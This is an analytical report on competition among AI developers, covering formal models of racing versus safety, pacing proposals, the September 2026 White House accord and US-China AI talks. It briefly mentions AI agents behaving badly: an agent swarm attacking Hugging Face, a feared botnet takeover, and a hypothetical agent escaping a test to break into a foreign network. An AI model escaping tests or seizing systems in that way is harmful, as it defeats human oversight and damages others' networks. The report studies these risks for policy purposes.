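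Companies that fall behind have sometimes given up, as the model predicts. In early 2025 the Chinese start-up 01.AI stopped training very large models of its own and built products on DeepSeek's instead. This avoided duplicate work but left one fewer company looking for a different approach.

Prices have fallen steeply. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80 percent in June 2025, and Anthropic charged a third as much for Opus 4.5 as for the previous version. Better software and chips would have lowered costs under a monopoly too, but a monopolist would have had less reason to pass the savings on to customers.

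Rivalry has probably also raised spending, since a company without competitors could wait for cheaper chips. But while chips remain scarce, part of any extra spending only affects which company gets them. The industry is then closer to the example with a fixed stock of computing power, where duplication is most harmful.

The amount of duplication depends partly on secrecy, because each rival that can't read about an experiment may have to repeat it. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training methods, partly for competitive reasons. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had started delaying some of its generative AI papers by six months.

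But competition has also led companies to publish. A company that is behind can win users and influence by giving away what the leader sells. DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025 along with an account of how it had trained the model, and in August OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019. Rivalry therefore leads companies to share some results and withhold others, and they tend to withhold those that would help competitors most.

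Nobody has measured how much of the companies' research overlaps, but other companies quickly imitated OpenAI's first reasoning model, which suggests that a lot of it does. Some of the overlap is useful, because a few of the imitators needed much less computing power, and a single lab might have been slower to look for that saving.

Rivalry has very likely sped up AI development so far, mainly by attracting money and pushing companies to release what they had already developed. The size of the effect is uncertain because there is no case of a single company developing AI alone to compare with. The effect could weaken, and a joint project could eventually be faster than several separate ones, if chips stay scarce, companies become more secretive and training runs keep growing.

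### From better AI to wider progress

The hopeful claim is that rivalry speeds up technological progress in general, but faster AI development helps other fields only if people use AI in them. Rivalry helps by making models cheap and widely available. A university laboratory that can't afford the best model may still gain from a cheaper one that is a year old.

Rivalry also draws resources away from other fields. Chips used to train another similar chatbot can't run climate models, and engineers who might have designed batteries or medical devices earn far more at an AI company. The benefit to technology as a whole is therefore smaller than the gain in AI capability, unless AI systems soon do enough research in those fields to make up for the loss.

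In May 2024 Google DeepMind described AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, but did not release the code. Other groups set out to rebuild it. By the time DeepMind released the code for academic use in November, the American start-up Chai Discovery already had a comparable program, and soon afterwards a team at MIT released another that companies could use freely. The rivals repeated months of DeepMind's work, but they also gave drug companies an alternative to a program they were not licensed to use.

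Even excellent AI speeds up only part of the work in most fields. Take a medicine that needs three years of laboratory research and seven years of trials and approval. If AI doubles the speed of the laboratory work, the total falls from ten years to 8.5. If much better AI makes that work ten times as fast, the total falls to 7.3 years, so the fivefold improvement in speed saves only another 1.2 years. Shortening the remaining seven would require faster ways to test medicines safely, and a race to build the best general-purpose model gives companies little reason to work on that.

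## How racing can cut spending on safety

Companies that race to build better AI could also speed up research on keeping it under control, but chips and researchers assigned to safety can't work on a company's next AI system, and a rival that assigns fewer may finish first. There are several formal models of how much safety rivals would give up in this position. Nobody has data on AI catastrophes, so the probabilities in these models are illustrative. The models are more useful for working out what makes rivals careful or careless.

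### When carelessness buys speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so if the winner chose 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 percent.

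A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility and ranges from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two completely hostile teams don't know how capable either of them is, and µ equals 1. If one lowers its safety level, *s*, by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth *s*, so it gains 0.01 × *s*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now slightly more dangerous, which reduces that gain by 0.01 × ½. Cutting safety therefore benefits a team as long as *s* is above 0.5. Both teams end up at 0.5, where neither gains by changing its safety level, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

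With five teams, each expects to win one time in five, so the expected loss from the same cut falls to 0.01 × ⅕. The teams choose a safety level of 0.2, which makes the chance of disaster 80 percent. In general, *n* teams choose a safety level of µ/(*en*), capped at 1. This happens even though no team is malicious or mistaken about the danger. More teams make it worse because each is less likely to win, and only the winner's carelessness matters.

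The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, completely hostile (*e* = 1) | 50 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
| Five, completely hostile | 80 percent | 83 percent | 83 percent |
| Two, half as hostile (*e* = 0.5) | 0 percent | 56 percent | 42 percent |
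| Five, half as hostile | 60 percent | 72 percent | 67 percent |

Less hostility between teams always lowers the risk of disaster. So does a higher µ, which means that talent and resources matter more relative to cutting corners. If µ is 3, five hostile teams that don't know their own capability or one another's have a 40 percent chance of disaster, compared with 80 percent at a lower µ.

The teams are safest when they know nothing about how capable any team is. When everyone knows who is ahead, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. Suppose a leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.8. A completely hostile rival could then win with a safety level just under 0.5, and it would rather take a nearly even chance of success than let the leader win. The leader is secure only if it cuts its safety to 0.3, because the rival could then win only by giving up all precautions,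 which would make disaster certain. If the two teams are equally capable, the leader's safety level falls to zero, so parity is the most dangerous condition in this version of the race.

The finding about information depends on the model's assumptions, though. Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its safety level only once. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms watch each other over time, and finds that seeing a rival stop usually makes it easier for a firm to stop too.

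Adding teams can even reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With *e* at 0.5 and µ at 6, the chance of disaster is about 2 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster hurts every team equally. A company that alone suffered from its mistakes would have more reason to be careful. This is roughly the case for ordinary faults, since an AI company loses customers if its product deletes their files, but not for extreme risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies neglect catastrophic risks in particular, because falling behind competitors threatens a company's survival more visibly than a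 rare disaster does. It recommends compulsory insurance, so that insurers would demand minimum precautions.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study how firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. Competition could be harmless if new firms brought enough money for both speed and safety.

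They also find that above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose that success is worth 100 to the winner, that doom is a loss of 200 for every firm, and that the chance of doom is 40 percent. A firm with no rivals would expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, so it would not build AGI. But if a rival is going to build it, staying out is worth −0.4 × 200 = −80. Joining gives the firm an even chance of winning if doom is avoided, so joining is worth 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 200 = −50. The firm therefore joins, although both firms would be better off if neither built AGI.

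The loss from doom counts equally in both totals, so making it larger would not change the decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which rivals race however large the catastrophe would be. The result in the example depends on the firm believing that its entry adds no risk. If joining raised the chance of doom from 40 to 50 percent, the firm would still join if the loss were 200, since its total would be −75 if it joined and −80 if it stayed out, but it would stay out if the loss were 1,000. So a firm might race because it believes, perhaps wrongly, that the danger will be the same without it.

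This model gives more reason for optimism about what governments could do. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. When there are few firms, extra resources may make AGI safer, because developers can do more safety work as well as move faster. Restricting chips could then make AGI less safe. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. The researchers also think a cautious public project could make private firms more careful, and that rivals should slow down if one firm convincingly commits to caution.

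### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, numerically models a race between three AI labs during a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab gives 5 percent of its computing power to safety research and divides the rest between serving customers and research on more capable AI.

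A catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI system, would destroy everything all three labs hope to earn. The hazard is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month if it hasn't happened yet. It rises with capability and with the speed at which capability grows, and it falls as the labs learn more about safety. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by almost two-thirds. A lab that slows down therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level, but it also spends more months exposed to the hazard at that level.

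A common rule would set one research share for all three labs, chosen to maximise their combined payoff. Gan compares it with an unrestricted race and with two intermediate cases:

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7 percent | 30 months | 47 percent |
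| Labs choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33 percent | 55 months | 12 percent |
| Common rule with no time limit | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |

The labs race for two reasons. A lab that causes a catastrophe ruins the other two as well, but it considers only its own loss, so it ignores two-thirds of the damage. The labs also compete for a commercial prize worth half the industry's value, and finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning it. If one lab is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other, its chance of winning rises from a third to 55 percent. But a lab can improve its odds only by lowering its rivals' odds, so when all three speed up together, none of them benefits.

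Each force affects how much risk reduction a lab demands before it accepts another month of delay. Gan adds up the monthly hazards and asks how much one more month would lower the total. Under the common rule, the delay is worthwhile if the total falls by at least 0.25 percent, which is the monthly discount rate, or the cost of waiting for profits. A racing lab requires a fall of at least *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the discount rate, *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, this comes to 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 percent, which is 33 times the threshold under the common rule.

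Most of that 8.3 percent comes from the contest for the prize, but Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The race's 18-month length and 75 percent chance of catastrophe are also inputs rather than results, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model calculates how differently the same labs would behave under a common rule.

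Gan also gives a case in which racing carries a 25 percent risk. The common rule lowers that to 3.8 percent, so the gap between the two risks is 21 percentage points instead of 69. The labs spend 0.72 percent of their computing power on research, which by Gan's formula makes the dangerous period last about 48 months. Even 25 percent is well above the median answers of 5 to 10 percent in the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites. When the risk is below about 12 percent, the model can explain the race without a prize, because impatience and disregard for the other labs' losses are enough to raise research above half of all computing power.

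How much each force contributes is less certain than the gap itself, because the answer depends on which force is removed first. Removing the prize first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, so the contest seems to explain nearly all of the gap. If each lab instead first takes full account of the hazard it creates, the risk falls to 33 percent with the prize still in place. The order matters because the forces multiply each other: a lab that ignores two-thirds of the damage is more easily tempted by a prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65 percent of the gap in the main case and 44 percent in the milder one.

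The 69 months should not be taken literally either. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months regardless of what the labs do, which means it grows roughly 2,900-fold over that period. By the end, 0.06 percent of a lab's computing power is more than one and a half times all the computing power it had at the start. Investors would be unlikely to pay for such growth if better models were years away. The rule with a 12-month limit is more realistic, but it still leaves a 47 percent risk.

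### More labs, open research and audits

In Gan's model, adding labs speeds up the race. Two labs would use 11 percent of their computing power for research and face a 53 percent risk, while four or five would use 95 percent, the most the model allows, and face an 81 percent risk. Each extra lab is another rival to take the prize from, and it makes every lab responsible for a smaller share of the total danger.

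In this comparison, splitting the industry among more labs doesn't by itself make it more dangerous. If each new lab adds a fixed amount of danger, labs may respond by slowing down, but total risk still rises with each additional lab, from one to five. The most consistent result across the three models is therefore that risk rises with the number of rivals, despite the exception in *Racing to the Precipice*.

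Open research would remove both forces. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could gain an advantage by moving faster. Each lab's research would also help every lab finish sooner and add to a danger they all shared. A lab would then weigh the same benefits and risks that the common rule accounts for, and would choose the same pace. Open research differs from publishing a finished model's weights, which need not reveal how the lab made the model.

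Real companies publish much less than that, and Gan concedes that publication delays, secret research and foreign rivals would all bring back some of the pressure to race. Full publication also fits poorly with the hope that parity will speed up invention. It would create almost perfect parity, but the labs would slow down because none of them could gain by being first.

Safety audits don't remove that gain. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026, for example, provides for audits but sets no speed limit. Gan calculates that if audits pushed every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, racing labs would raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent. The risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent, while the same safety share under a common rule would cut it to 4.1 percent. If safety research became a quarter more productive, the risk would fall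 to 63 percent if the labs kept their old pace, but they would speed up and raise it to 66 percent.

A reduction of 21 percentage points is still large, and a bit more than one lab could achieve by slowing down alone. If one lab cut its research to the level set by the common rule, the other two would slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would fall to 57 percent. The rivals in Gan's model therefore slow down when one lab does, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect, but not nearly enough to make up for the lack of an agreement.

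Safety doesn't always compete with speed, though all these models assume it does. Parrack (2026) notes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Precautions that prevent such setbacks may not slow a company down overall, and a racing company has good reason to take them. This supports the hope that safety can keep pace, but only for problems that show up early and hurt the company responsible. A flaw that stays hidden until an AI system is very powerful would not delay anyone beforehand.

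Gan's result also requires that AI become safer with time. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only prolong the danger, so racing labs would not choose to slow down and a common rule would not require it.

### Whether a clear lead buys safety

One proposed response to close competition is to widen the leader's lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States and its allies need a healthy lead over China so that they can give up part of it to work on safety. They might pause for six months while AI is rapidly improving itself, or move much of their computing power to alignment research. He thinks a two-year lead would leave room for this, but that with a two-month lead the United States would almost certainly race ahead without pausing.

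Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty could achieve the same result. A Cold War power would have gained little by secretly building extra warheads, but a country that secretly broke an AI agreement might gain a decisive advantage within months. He would therefore offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. China would get a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits, and would accept limits on dangerous technology in return.

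In the public version of Armstrong's race, a leader's safety rises in proportion to its lead, which supports the first part of this argument. Gan's 12-month case suggests that a year can matter a lot. But Gan's three labs all slow down together, and one country would find that much harder to achieve if its own companies were still racing one another.

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) makes a similar case for a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic expects a close race to push American and Chinese companies to release models without enough testing, and to make governments reluctant to regulate them. It recommends stricter export controls and action against distillation. It also thinks China would be more willing to cooperate on safety if the United States were far ahead.

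By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wanted to use some of the lead over China for safety work. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. But according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei also believes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. China's best open-weight model was about three months behind in early December. Even if unreleased American models double that lead to six months, it would cover only half of a one-year delay.

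No American company can use the country's lead over China to slow down on its own, either. In May, the best models of the four leading American companies were within about two months of one another. A company that stopped for six months would fall behind the others long before China caught up, so a national lead gives companies time for safety work only if something restrains the leading companies together.

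Parrack thinks the United States can slow down without falling behind because its main advantage is computing power, of which it has about nine times as much as China. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. The American company could therefore match the Chinese company's pace with 29 percent of its computing power and use the other 71 percent for safety, security and customers. The estimate assumes that the two companies' models start out equally good, and Parrack warns that China could erase much of the American lead by stealing or distilling models.

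It is less clear that a leader would want to give up some of its lead for safety. In Armstrong's race, the winner gains nothing from winning by more, so the leader can use its whole lead for safety. Anthropic writes that competition with China has no finish line. If so, a bigger lead always brings more customers or more military power, and a leader that slows down for safety loses some of that benefit. In Anthropic's hopeful scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing, and Anthropic describes the lead as a chance to set rules and spread American AI rather than to slow down.

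In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a related objection about Anthropic. The company is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and it is preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors who buy them will presumably expect it to stay ahead. In September, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, the only step it committed to take regardless of its rivals. That would help others verify a slowdown but would not cause one.

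However, a catastrophe would ruin the leader too, so it has a selfish reason to be careful once it feels safe from its rivals. How careful it is depends on whether it believes the danger is real. Amodei evidently does, but the head of another company or a government might not.

A country also has to race to get a large lead. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes the country's opponents more likely to race too, and that supporters of racing overestimate the benefits of winning. Suppose the chance of disaster is 50 percent in a close race and would fall by 30 percentage points if a country gained a clear lead and used it for safety work. If trying to gain that lead adds 10 points of risk, the attempt reduces the danger only if the country has more than a one-in-three chance of both gaining the lead and using it that way.

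The country falling behind might also launch a preventive attack. Bauschard cites a 2025 report that says China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before an American lead became permanent, and Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first. A leading country that meant to use its extra time for safety could not easily prove it.

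## When rivals slow down together

A country could prove more by slowing down at the same time as its rival, while each monitors the other. The usual objection is that both would cheat. The teams in Armstrong's race do take fewer precautions, but they choose only once, whereas real companies and governments can respond when a rival speeds up.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would pace themselves, that is, improve their AI no faster than safety work advances.

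Each firm can develop its AI at any speed from 0, which is a pause, to 1, the fastest possible, and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, *g*, between 0 and 1, and its level sets a threshold. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm's AI is at or below that threshold. Above it, both firms face that risk, which may grow as AI gets further ahead of safety knowledge. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If an AI is already above the threshold, pausing removes the danger only once safety knowledge catches up.

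A firm's profit grows at rate α if only that firm races and shrinks at rate β if only its rival races. When both race, each firm's profit grows at rate α − β, which is positive because α is larger than β.

Suppose both firms are exactly at the threshold. If they race rather than pace, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). A hazard below that figure costs less than the extra growth brings in, so the firms race. Now take a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. Slowing to the pace of safety costs this leader (1 − *g*)α in profit growth, which is more, because the rival doesn't slow down in return. If the hazard is above that higher figure, slowing down for a while pays even against such a rival, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, a situation in which neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone. Between the two figures, racing and pacing are both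 equilibria. (When the hazard varies, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant level that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.)

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, so either outcome is possible. One firm starts at the threshold with a lead of 0.1. If both firms race from the start, the leader's future profits are worth 0.3448 per unit of its current profit. If the leader slows down until its rival catches up and both then race, its future profits are worth 0.3396, so racing from the start is better. But if both firms pace once they are level, slowing down is worth about 0.37 by the same formulas. Whether the leader should slow down depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up.

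Restraint also depends on the size of the lead. A leader that is 0.5 ahead has to wait five times as long for its rival, and slowing down is then worth only about 0.337 even if the rival cooperates, so the leader would rather race. Near-parity therefore helps restraint in this model but destroys it in the public version of Armstrong's race. The models differ because Armstrong's teams race to a finish line, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms compete indefinitely and can respond to each other. Armstrong's result would be the better guide if the first actor to reach some level of AI could dominate everyone else, because that level would be a finish line.

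### How much danger it takes

The cutoffs are high if profits grow quickly. Suppose the unit of time in the example is a year, so racing together multiplies both firms' profits by 2.7 each year. Hazards of 0.5 and 1 then mean 39 and 63 percent chances of disaster within a year. Firms that cared only about profit would race at any risk below 39 percent a year, far above the 5 to 10 percent that AI researchers typically give for the total risk of disaster.

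No company's profits can grow like that for long. If α and β were a tenth as large, racing together would add about 10 percent to profits each year, and the cutoffs would fall to about 5 and 10 percent a year. Fudenberg and Koh also point out that the firms in their model count only lost profits. Executives who cared about other people, or about their own lives, would slow down at lower levels of danger. But the faster AI makes its owners rich, the greater the danger must be before self-interest makes them slow down, which is a problem for anyone who wants both restraint and rapid progress.

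Better safety research helps because firms that pace give up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs in the original example drop from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. But better safety research can't always rule out a race. When the hazard rises steadily with the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium however close the pace of safety research comes to the firms' top speed, because racing firms then get ahead of safety so slowly that they are in little danger.

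Firms can also put off pausing for too long. Once AI is far above the threshold, safety would take so long to catch up that they prefer to keep racing. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and time measured in years, two evenly matched firms would pause only if safety could catch up within about six weeks. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's example are very impatient, so real firms might accept a longer pause.

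### The threat to race

Two firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other speeds up. The threat is believable when the hazard stays below the higher cutoff, because racing is then the best response to a rival that races. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms in this position can pace permanently if and only if both are better off pacing together than racing together.

Threatening to resume racing is milder than threatening sabotage, since nobody attacks anybody. But in the simplest form of this threat, if one company mistakes a harmless training run for a breach, both race from then on. Real rivals would want a limited punishment, such as racing for a few months, though that would deter less.

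Public promises can matter more here than between states on the edge of war. When racing and pacing are both equilibria, a firm that expects its rival to pace has no reason to break its own promise to pace, and an announcement may be enough to create that expectation. If the hazard were lower, the same announcement would not work, because each firm would gain by racing even if it had promised not to.

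Secret models weaken the threat because companies often use a new model internally before releasing it, so a firm that breaks the agreement may race for some time before its rival notices. If the delay is *L*, the cheat gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), which it keeps even if the rival then races too. With time measured in years, a constant hazard and the other figures as before, pacing survives a delay of up to about seven months when the hazard is 0.9, but only about one month when it is 0.6. A company that kept its models secret for four months would therefore honour the agreement at a hazard of 0.9 and break it at 0.6.

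Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest that independent evaluators, such as METR's staff, could work inside a company and provide this information.

The model has only two firms, and safety knowledge advances at the same speed no matter how much they spend on it. If there were six firms, one could spoil the arrangement for the other five by refusing to cooperate. The model is also hard to apply to AI companies because they disagree about where the safety threshold is.

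### When states would accept a moratorium

States might be harder to restrain than firms, because the winner of a race between states could dominate the loser. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. A safe win is worth 1. If the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, in which case both states suffer a harm of size *C*.

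Suppose two equally capable states are fairly certain what superintelligence requires. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival wins 82 percent of the time, so racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), where *C* is how bad losing control is relative to how good winning is. Pausing is therefore better when *C* is greater than about 1.6. If the rival is racing, a state that pauses has only an 18 percent chance of winning, and pausing is better only when *C* exceeds 8.9.

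The formulas of Roussel and colleagues give these stable outcomes for equal states and for a leader with an 88 percent chance of winning when both sides make the same choice:

| Stable outcome | Equal states | One clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 1.4 |
| Both race or both pause, depending on trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| The leader pauses and the follower races | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
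| Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Equal states can sustain a pause at a fairly low *C*, but only if they trust each other. A clear leader doesn't need to trust the follower, because once *C* passes 1.4 it will pause whatever the follower does. The follower then becomes the obstacle, because racing is its best chance of catching up. Pausing gets easier if losing safely is less bad, for example because both countries would share the benefits. If a safe loss is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the two thresholds for equal states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9.

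A government that equated losing control with human extinction would surely put *C* above 9. But many leaders don't believe the risk is anywhere near 15 percent. Roussel and colleagues think perceptions are changing and cite opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed in 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. The order is poor evidence of a lasting trend, since President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Two of the seven researchers also work for the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe.

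The model's "moratorium" is also much milder than a lasting ban. When both states pause, one of them still eventually builds superintelligence safely and takes the winner's prize. The result therefore supports slower and more careful development. It doesn't show that a state would give up superintelligence altogether, or keep waiting if nobody found a way to make it safe.

### From an open letter to an accord

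In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government, in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. Fudenberg and Koh report 1,386 signatories. Signing required little of the employees, but it showed that many people close to the work thought the companies couldn't slow down safely without outside help.

Amodei took up the idea in September, writing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the swarm of OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak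 for researchers to learn much from them, but that current models give researchers plenty to study.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments where the law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support.

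The first step does roughly what Fudenberg and Koh recommend, provided the evaluators can tell outsiders what they see. If the evaluators report only to the company that admits them, its rivals learn nothing and can respond no sooner than before.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable but proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators inside the companies. The legislation would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would pace frontier development more generally. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. If a new generation takes six months to build, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to nine months and cuts the pace by a third. That delay is far short of the extra year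 or two that Amodei had hoped for in September, unless the wait applies to several generations in a row.

Between the two essays, the White House obtained a voluntary agreement. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Musk for xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

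- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole system and receives the reports.

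The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it acknowledges that laws might follow. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

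The accord relies on audits but sets no speed limit, and in Gan's model that combination leads labs to race harder. It also sends the auditors' findings to each company's own board rather than to its rivals, so it does little to expose a secret race. The regular meetings may be more useful, because if the companies are in the middle range, where racing and pacing are both possible, they need a way to convince one another that they will all slow down.

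### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit it. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

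Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi called on both countries to address the security risks together and keep the technology under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported that the two leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails", which don't commit either country to anything measurable.

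The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said more specifically that the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In 2024 Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement, that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can easily check whether the other keeps such a promise, but each has its own reason to keep it, since no government wants its weapons to start a war by mistake.

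The incident channel could prevent some false alarms. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese network, a prompt explanation from Washington might persuade Beijing that the break-in wasn't an attack. The channel would work less well in a real race, because a government that had broken in deliberately would offer the same explanation.

Meanwhile, the competition over chips continues. BigGo Finance reported that the United States tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the remaining disputes.

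### Objections to pacing

Many critics doubt that companies can police themselves. Amodei compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf answers that banks admit them only because the government makes them do so. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth as much as the employees at the next desk, he argues, they will soon apply for jobs at the company. If the AI industry's funders pay them well, they may be reluctant to criticise the industry. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001.

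Amodei has partly accepted this objection, since he wants the law to require evaluators. He also believes that companies can improve one another's behaviour without a law, through what he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies usually become more interested in the practices. This may well work for practices that require little sacrifice, but a company seems less likely to give up months of progress to impress job applicants.

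Another objection is that pacing would protect the companies already in the lead. Fudenberg and Koh mention the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among critics who warn that government intervention might mainly preserve incumbents' profits. The suspicion is reasonable, because competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and in the middle range of the model pacing makes both firms richer. Customers would wait longer for better AI and might pay more for it.

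How much pacing protects incumbents depends on the rule. Compulsory testing costs a small company proportionally more than a large one, and Karpf complains that Amodei wants to impose tests that Anthropic already carries out. A speed limit that applied only at the frontier would instead hold back the leaders while everyone else caught up, as the follower does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Companies that sincerely want to slow down should therefore be willing to accept a rule that would end their lead.

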